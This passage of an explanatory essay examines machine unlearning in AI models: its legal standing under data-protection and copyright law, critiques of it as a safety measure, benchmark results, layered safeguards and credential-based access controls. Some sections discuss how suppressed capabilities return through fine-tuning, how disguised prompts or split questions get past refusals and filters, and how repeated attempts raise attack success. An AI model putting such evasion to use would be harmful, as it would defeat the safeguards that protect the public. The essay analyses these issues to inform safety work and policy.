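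The questions he does want answered concern articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering a user. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarizes his advice that retrieving and reusing press articles in this way can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances. Unlearning would not prevent this kind of infringement, because a model retrained without any news articles could still retrieve one and paraphrase it.

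### Destroying datasets and models in the United States

US copyright law allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. A model that has memorized a novel might count as either. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models and training sets containing its articles. The court does not have to grant such a request and can choose a less drastic remedy. Bogen and colleagues note that courts have so far rejected claims that models are themselves derivative works (new works based on a protected one).

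The best-known settlement, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, required the company to destroy data but not to retrain or delete any model. Authors had sued Anthropic, and in June 2025 the judge ruled that training on their books was fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. The settlement left authors free to sue over infringing outputs.

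This makes sense if what the company did wrong was in how it got and kept the books. The authors won a very large remedy, but it involved no unlearning and left the books' influence on the models unchanged.

Training can infringe copyright even when the outputs contain no copies. The now-defunct company Ross Intelligence used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to help build a legal search engine. Its users received existing court opinions, which anybody may copy, so filtering its outputs would not have prevented the infringement. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the finding of infringement. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright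 lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in pending AI lawsuits almost immediately.

### Would the model have produced it anyway?

To win a copyright infringement case in the United States, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant copied their work, and creating something similar independently is a defence. An AI company might therefore retrain its model without the plaintiff's work, show that the new model still produces much the same output, and argue that the work didn't cause that output.

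Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect". The main problem is that other copies of the work, or works based on it, may remain in the training data. If a model can recite a press release that 40 websites carry, the test would probably rule out each copy in turn as the source, even though the wording obviously came from them. The Mickey Mouse pictures that CommonCanvas generated are a similar case, because the model's training data included personal photographs of the character.

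Copyright protects a work, not a particular file that contains it, so the court needs to know whether the output derives from the work, directly or indirectly. Evidence that the company had access to the work, together with a close resemblance between the work and the output, is more relevant to that question than evidence about any one file.

A plaintiff might argue the opposite, that the output changed when the company retrained without the work. This argument is somewhat more convincing but also flawed, because two models trained on identical data can give different outputs. Suppose the original model draws a disputed picture in 3 of 1,000 attempts and the retrained one in 1 of 1,000. Chance alone would often produce a difference that small. Even a large difference could come from the randomness of training, so an expert would have to train several models with the work and several without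 it.

The comparison would be better evidence if the company removed every copy, excerpt and imitation of the work before retraining. If the retrained model still produced a distinctive output, that would support a defence of independent creation. But the company would have to find all of those documents in a web-scale corpus, and someone would still have to judge whether the two models' outputs are similar by the standards of copyright law.

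### Whether unlearning counts as compliance

The Board's opinion lists unlearning among the measures that may help to justify using personal data. It suggests that a company could consider unlearning techniques when people report that a model has memorized or recited their data, but it doesn't say that any technique amounts to erasure. The CNIL's guidance of February 2025 accepts that cost, impossibility or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns a model.

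The FTC's settlements with Everalbum and WW International required the companies to delete the affected models and did not give them the option of editing the models instead. No regulator or court appears to have approved any unlearning method as sufficient for a large language model, or to have ruled out all such methods.

Several technical questions therefore have no legal answer yet. Article 17 sets no permitted distance from the retrained reference, so nobody knows whether a certificate with ε = 0.1 would count as erasure, or whether it would be relevant at all. It is also unsettled whether information counts as erased if a chatbot never reveals it but someone with the parameters could recover it through further training. Old copies of open-weight models raise another question. The GDPR requires an organization to tell recipients of personal data about an erasure unless this is impossible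 or takes disproportionate effort, and a developer may not know who downloaded its model.

Neither data-protection law nor copyright law entitles anyone to have general scientific knowledge removed from a model. A publisher can object if a model reproduces a virology paper, but copyright protects the paper's wording, not the facts it reports. Data-protection law covers information about people, so it could apply to a patient described in the paper but not to how the virus enters cells. If a developer removed every protected sentence and personal detail, the model could still explain that mechanism without breaching either law.

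## The argument that unlearning cannot guarantee outputs or uses

Data-protection and copyright law offer little to anyone who worries that a model can explain how a virus enters cells. A remedy would have to come from safety policy, where some researchers and policymakers have proposed unlearning. Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that such proposals expect too much. Their paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods do:

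1. Suppressing an output does not remove the training data behind it.
2. Removing training data does not ensure that a model stops producing similar output.
3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs.
4. Outputs are not the same thing as the uses people make of them.
5. Targeted changes can have unintended side effects.

Some of these claims follow from the meaning of the words and will stay true however good the methods get. Others depend on what today's methods do, so experiments can support or weaken them.

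### Suppression without removal

A filter that checks replies changes none of the model's parameters, so by definition it removes nothing from the model. Bogen and colleagues add that most methods published as unlearning for generative models aim only at suppression. They think these methods have more in common with alignment, or training a model to behave as its developers want.

Methods that edit the parameters could in principle remove something, so definitions don't settle whether the claim holds for them. The experiments mostly support the claim for these methods too. In Deeb and Roger's tests, for example, most of the targeted facts from Llama 3's main training remained after the edits.

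Suppression can even require keeping the unwanted material. A filter has to recognize Spider-Man to block him. Bogen and colleagues mention that Facebook once asked users to upload intimate pictures so that it could identify and remove copies shared without consent.

### Removal without suppression

A chatbot gives every possible next word some probability, so it can eventually produce almost any text unless the developer excludes unlikely words. Even a network with random, untrained parameters would guess the last seven digits of the choir secretary's number about once in ten million attempts. Removal therefore guarantees nothing about outputs, but no model could provide such a guarantee, so that standard can't help anyone choose between methods.

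A more useful question is how often the unwanted output appears, and only experiments can answer it. Models retrained without memorized passages still completed many of those passages when near-duplicates stayed in the data, but hardly any after a much stricter filter. Retraining without some of TOFU's invented authors cut the rate of revealing replies to direct questions by about three quarters. Removing data often greatly reduces the unwanted output, and the size of the reduction depends mainly on what related text stays in the training data.

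### Models and their outputs

A model's reply depends on both its parameters and the prompt, and a test can try only some prompts. People who judge a model by its outputs can therefore be wrong in two ways.

People who judge unlearning by a model's outputs may conclude too much about its parameters or its responses to untested prompts. Lee and colleagues edited a model until its predictions on ordinary text nearly matched those of a model never trained on Korean, but the edited model still relearned Korean much faster than the other model learned it. In another case, some edited models failed direct questions about the *Challenger* disaster but still answered the reverse questions.

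The user can also supply information that the model lacks. Bogen and colleagues criticize safety evaluations that rely on the multiple-choice WMDP benchmark because its format doesn't allow for this. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about biology papers well when the prompt included the abstract.

Output tests still have some use despite this mismatch, which both logic and evidence support. If a model gives the unwanted answer, it can still supply it. Failure to give the answer is much weaker evidence that the model can't, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried to get the answer.

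### School chemistry and the user's own knowledge

The same paragraph can help one reader pass an exam and help another hurt someone, so the text alone does not determine its use. Bogen and colleagues compare this with software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The model, its scores and a magistrate's bail decision are separate, and improving the model does not control the decision.

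Their main example is chemistry. Someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry. To prevent a model from doing so, a developer might have to remove that material, which would take away far too much. Making a molecule also requires more than its formula, and whether a person can do it depends partly on what they already know. A user might have a recipe from elsewhere and need help understanding it, or might lack only the details of one harmless-looking reaction.

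Suppose that making a harmful substance takes five pieces of knowledge. Four are ordinary chemistry, and the fifth is a rare technique that the developer has removed from its model.

| User | What the user already knows | What the model can add | Does the user end up with all five? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | Nothing | The ordinary chemistry | No |
| Chemistry graduate | The ordinary chemistry | Nothing new | No |
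| Beginner with a stolen recipe | The rare technique | The ordinary chemistry | Yes |

Removing the technique stops the graduate and the ordinary beginner, but not the person with the recipe. To stop that person too, the developer would have to remove some of the ordinary chemistry. If one in 100,000 people who ask about an ordinary reaction has such a recipe and intends harm, this removal would also leave the other 99,999 without a useful answer.

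The point about users follows from logic alone, but whether a model can work out dangerous facts from school-level knowledge has to be tested, and Bogen and colleagues report no experiment on it. The closest test comes from the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, which kept their general knowledge but scored at chance on one of the two tests of hazardous biology. Models of that size apparently couldn't rebuild the missing facts. Much larger models can now combine more facts without writing out the steps, so they might do better.

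Bogen and colleagues also set aside the question of whether the user could have found the same help with a search engine. The answer matters because unlearning can prevent only the harm that the model would have added. They note that companies' safety frameworks often define risk in terms of both the model and the user. For example, the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework they cite considers whether a model helps an expert develop a new kind of threat or gives someone with basic training much better help than before.

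### Side effects and dual-use concepts

The claim about side effects is purely empirical, because no definition implies that a targeted change must damage anything else. Edits to finished models often damage related knowledge. In the DUSK benchmark, gradient ascent on one document roughly halved the score for facts that four other documents also contained. Filtering data before training can cause less damage. The hazardous-biology filter did not lower scores on general knowledge or common sense.

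Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, tested whether a model can lose the harmful uses of a concept and keep the harmless ones. They collected 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 concepts, such as encryption and disinformation. Each pair has a harmful answer, which belongs to the forget set, and a harmless answer about the same concept, which belongs to the retain set. They fine-tuned models on both sets and then tried to remove the harmful one. Another AI model scored the replies, and the difference between the two scores measures how well a model separates the two uses. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

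| Model | Harmfulness on harmful questions | Helpfulness on harmless questions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both sets | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then edited with gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then edited with SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then edited with RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless set only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
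| Fine-tuned on the harmless set and on refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The model fine-tuned only on the harmless set is the retrained reference for the fine-tuning stage, and it was both safer and more helpful than any edited model. The damage therefore came from the editing methods and was not an unavoidable result of separating harmful from harmless uses. Removing the data would also have suppressed harmful outputs here, presumably because the model already refused most harmful requests and had learned the bad behaviour only from the forget set.

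The gap may be smaller for larger models. With RMU, the difference between the scores rose from 0.26 to 0.53 as Qwen models grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters, though Kale and Harris trained no reference at the largest size. Their benchmark also leaves out inherently malicious topics such as bioterrorism. Different AI models wrote the harmful and harmless answers, so differences in style may have made the answers easier to tell apart.

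Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning could also make a model less safe, because a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to notice and avoid them in new code. Rathi and Radford's medical experiments give mixed evidence on this kind of blind spot, since filtering tokens made it easier to teach a model which questions to refuse, but filtering whole documents didn't. But recognizing a subject is easier than spotting a flaw in a program, so the warning may still hold for code.

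### Whether privacy is the easier case

Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because a privacy request concerns identifiable data. They expect unlearning to be harder for general knowledge spread over many documents, and hardest for knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts or when combined with other skills. They also doubt that targeted removal can reliably correct a model's values, which they think emerge from its knowledge and abilities as a whole.

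That ranking fits the evidence on shared knowledge, but their description of removing specific training examples as "relatively straightforward" is too optimistic for large models. No method tested by Pawelczyk and colleagues removed all four kinds of poison, even with a complete list of the poisoned examples. Barez and colleagues themselves note that damage from repeated requests can accumulate, since each edit starts from a model damaged by earlier ones. They also point out that legal rules treat deletion as all or nothing, while unlearning methods remove data only to a degree.

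A method can also work technically and still fail to give the person what they wanted. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, distinguish never knowing something (or forgetting it exactly), forgetting it imperfectly, and knowing it but not acting on it. In their example, anonymous posts falsely accuse a man called Dorian of fraud, and a language model trained on the posts repeats the accusation. Dorian wants the accusation gone, but an approximate edit might leave traces of it.

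Aslam and colleagues argue that even perfect suppression may not be enough. If a state secretly recorded where its citizens went, they could rightly object to its having the records even if it could be trusted never to use them. The distinction between removal and suppression therefore matters morally in privacy cases. It matters much less for virology, where nobody is wronged merely because a model contains the knowledge, and the concern is what people could do with it.

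Aslam and colleagues also rely on the principle that people can be obliged to do only what they can do. Nobody can oblige a friend to forget an embarrassing evening, because people can't forget at will, but a company can retrain a model. When Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, it removed explicit pictures from the training data but chose to keep the work of artists who had objected. Aslam and colleagues conclude that the company could have done more for the artists. The example shows that a company can leave data out of a new version it already plans to train, but not that it could afford to retrain after every request. Copies of the older version also stayed in circulation.

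### What policymakers were told

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, prepared for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, told governments that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", such as helping with explosives, biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. Bogen and colleagues quote this as a notable example of the claims they criticize, but they leave out the end of the passage, which warns that unlearning methods often fail to work robustly and may harm desirable knowledge. The full passage is more cautious than their quotation suggests, though its opening sentence alone would give readers too much confidence in unlearning.

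The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is more qualified. It puts "unlearning" in quotation marks and describes the methods as training meant to "actively suppress" harmful capabilities, although the same entry later calls them a targeted way of "removing" such capabilities. It says the methods can make models substantially safer but sacrifice some positive uses, and that robust results have been hard to achieve. The report presents unlearning as one of many safeguards, alongside data filtering, refusal training, content filters and monitoring. It adds that data filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

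A similar confusion appears in privacy policy. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, held a roundtable on unlearning in July 2025. In its report, FPF (2025) described unlearning as a response to concerns that include generative systems leaking sensitive information to users. That concern is about outputs, so removing particular training examples might not resolve it.

No government or company framework from 2025 or 2026 appears to rely on unlearning alone to make a model safe. In its 2025 approach to AGI safety, Google DeepMind says that restoring an unlearned capability should take about as many resources as creating it, a goal few methods have come near. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI protected its open-weight gpt-oss models with some techniques from a group that includes filtering harmful training data and training against tampering. OpenAI reported that versions fine-tuned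 to be harmful stayed below its high capability thresholds. This claim describes what an attacker achieved in a test, so it is more informative than a statement that the company had unlearned something.

### Who gets to use the word

In an ICML 2026 position paper, Yoon and colleagues argue that part of the problem is terminology. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for data removal and use terms such as suppression, editing, refusal or alignment for other work.

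They trace the confusion through the field's benchmarks. TOFU came with a retrained reference, but several later papers dropped that reference and rewarded models for failing to answer. MUSE, a benchmark built on books and news, compares privacy leakage with a retrained model but treats less recall of the forget set as better, regardless of how much the retrained model would recall. WMDP measures whether a capability has been suppressed, by testing whether a model does worse on hazardous topics, rather than whether it matches a model retrained without particular documents.

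The paper also answers five opposing views:

| Opposing view | Reply by Yoon and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Removing unsafe or unwanted behaviour is also a kind of forgetting. | The work is valuable, but somebody's policy sets its target, whereas data removal has a target fixed by the training data. |
| A model that reliably doesn't answer has forgotten enough. | That may be enough to prevent exposure, but the data's influence can persist in other abilities or return after further training. |
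| Nobody can retrain a frontier model just to get a reference. | Difficulty doesn't change the definition. Researchers can use a stated substitute or claim a different goal. |
| A retrained model is the wrong target, since it may invent answers or still know the deleted facts from other sources. | Unlearning promises neither accuracy nor silence. A developer who wants those has a different goal. |
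| The field could keep the broad term and add qualifiers such as "data" and "behaviour". | This is a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with its own guarantee and matching evidence. |

The reply about retraining costs is right as a matter of definition, but if a developer has neither a reference nor a good substitute, nobody can tell whether a claim of data removal is true. In that case, it is more honest to call the result suppression, even if the developer hoped to remove the data.

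Adding qualifiers to "unlearning" is probably the most realistic solution. Governments, companies and benchmark designers already use the broad term, and the proposed replacements conflict. Triantafillou and colleagues would keep "unlearning" for some of the work that Yoon and colleagues want to rename. Stricter terminology also wouldn't correct for a poor test, because a paper that claimed "data unlearning" but reported only how often its model failed to answer would still be misleading.

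### What a developer should disclose

Yoon and colleagues want anyone who claims to have removed data to report the reference model and how it was made. Ideally, this is a model retrained with the same settings. Otherwise, it could be a smaller retraining study or the last version saved before the forget set entered training, and the developer should explain what the substitute fails to capture. The developer should then report how much the updated model differs from the reference, including on useful tasks, under rephrased questions and in membership inference tests.

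They also ask for tests of derived capabilities. If the forget set consisted of worked mathematical solutions, the tests should use new problems of other kinds. If the forget set was poisoned, the tests should measure how often the trigger still works. In each case, the unlearned model should match the reference model's score rather than score as low as possible.

Bogen and colleagues put more weight on the legal or policy goal. They want experts to evaluate a particular method, together with filters and other parts of the system, against a particular set of rules. This implies that a developer should say which duty it is trying to meet and what steps it took, even when it can't promise perfect results.

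For safety claims, Barez and colleagues ask for evidence that a capability doesn't return under attack, in long conversations, after further training, or when the model combines its remaining knowledge. They also want developers to check harmless abilities. The three modes of forgetting described by Aslam and colleagues suggest that companies should also disclose whether they retrained the model, edited it or only blocked its replies.

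Under these demands, the company would report different things for different requests. For the choir's contact page, it would publish the forget set in a form that doesn't expose the secretary, the reference model or its substitute, and the distance between that model and the unlearned one. For virology, a reference model retrained without one paper would be no use, so the company would instead publish the questions the model can no longer answer, how much work it takes to restore the knowledge, and how much the model has lost in neighbouring areas of biology.

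### What partial measures can do

Bogen and colleagues object to promises that unlearning can deliver a model that does "everything but X", not to imperfect methods as such. They describe unlearning as one tool among several and accept that reasonable efforts may be enough in some legal contexts. They suggest that a judge or regulator might ask whether a company took sensible steps, rather than seek massive fines because a model still produced something similar.

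They compare this hope to what the computer scientist Ed Felten calls the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer. Nobody can build a computer that runs every program except harmful ones, because the flexibility that makes it useful also allows misuse. A single-purpose device such as a toaster can't be used to design a bioweapon, but it also can't do most of the useful things a computer can.

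The comparison is convincing for broad skills such as programming, where filtering out security material prevented only about a sixth of the improvement in Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. It is less convincing for bodies of specialized facts, because the models filtered for hazardous biology came fairly close to "everything but X" on the tests available and withstood a lot of further training on the removed subject. Bogen and colleagues also thought technical solutions were unlikely to improve significantly soon, but in 2026 Glarou and Jaggi made relearning medicine take about 20 times as much training as it does after filtering alone. That is a significant improvement, though far from a guarantee.

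An imperfect method can still be useful as one layer of protection. Suppose a model's training makes it refuse 90% of harmful requests, and a filter catches 80% of the harmful replies to the rest. Then 2% of harmful requests succeed. If unlearning makes half of those replies useless, the rate falls to 1%.

Without unlearning, someone who makes 100 independent attempts at the same question would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If unlearning only spoils half the replies at random, the chance is still about 63%. If it instead removes the answers to half of all such questions, repeated attempts don't help with those, and the average chance falls to about 43%. Testing each question only once can therefore fail to distinguish removal from random suppression, even though they differ greatly against a determined attacker.

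The layers can also fail together. A disguised prompt that gets past the refusals may also get past the filter, so multiplying their failure rates can greatly underestimate the combined risk. With open-weight models, users can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The main technical protection left is then whatever the parameters provide, and it has to withstand further training as well as adversarial prompts.

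### Checking the user as well as the answer

If the harm depends on who asks, a developer could take the user into account. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker could ask it in the same words. Unlearning affects both users equally, and a model that infers intent from the conversation has to rely on what users say about themselves.

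Wybitul proposes that experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what credentials each requires. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. Some laboratory protocols might require an identity check, which would cost under $2 per user, once. The most sensitive topics might require a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each reply as the model writes it, and check the user's credentials before showing anything restricted. It would also be harder to get a restricted answer by splitting a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones, because the system could restrict the parts too.

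To estimate the inconvenience, Wybitul imagines a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens. It would affect about 0.85% of queries, while an existing type of safety filter wrongly refuses around 0.5%. Extending the system to chemistry, computer security and other fields would affect more people.

Unlearning could still be part of such a system. Wybitul suggests removing restricted knowledge from the main model and placing it in small expert modules that work only for authorized users. Someone who tricked the system into not activating a module would also lose access to the knowledge inside it. Nobody had tested this combination of unlearning and distillation when Wybitul proposed it. The database for trusted users that O'Brien and colleagues suggested would be a simpler version.

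Access controls address how people use a model's outputs more directly than unlearning does, but they don't prevent all misuse. A qualified person can still misuse an answer or pass it on, because a certificate shows training rather than good intentions. Linking real names to sensitive questions also creates a record that could leak or help a government monitor researchers. Scientists in countries without recognized certificates could lose access to legitimate information. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters with the restricted knowledge still in them, the developer can no longer check who is asking.
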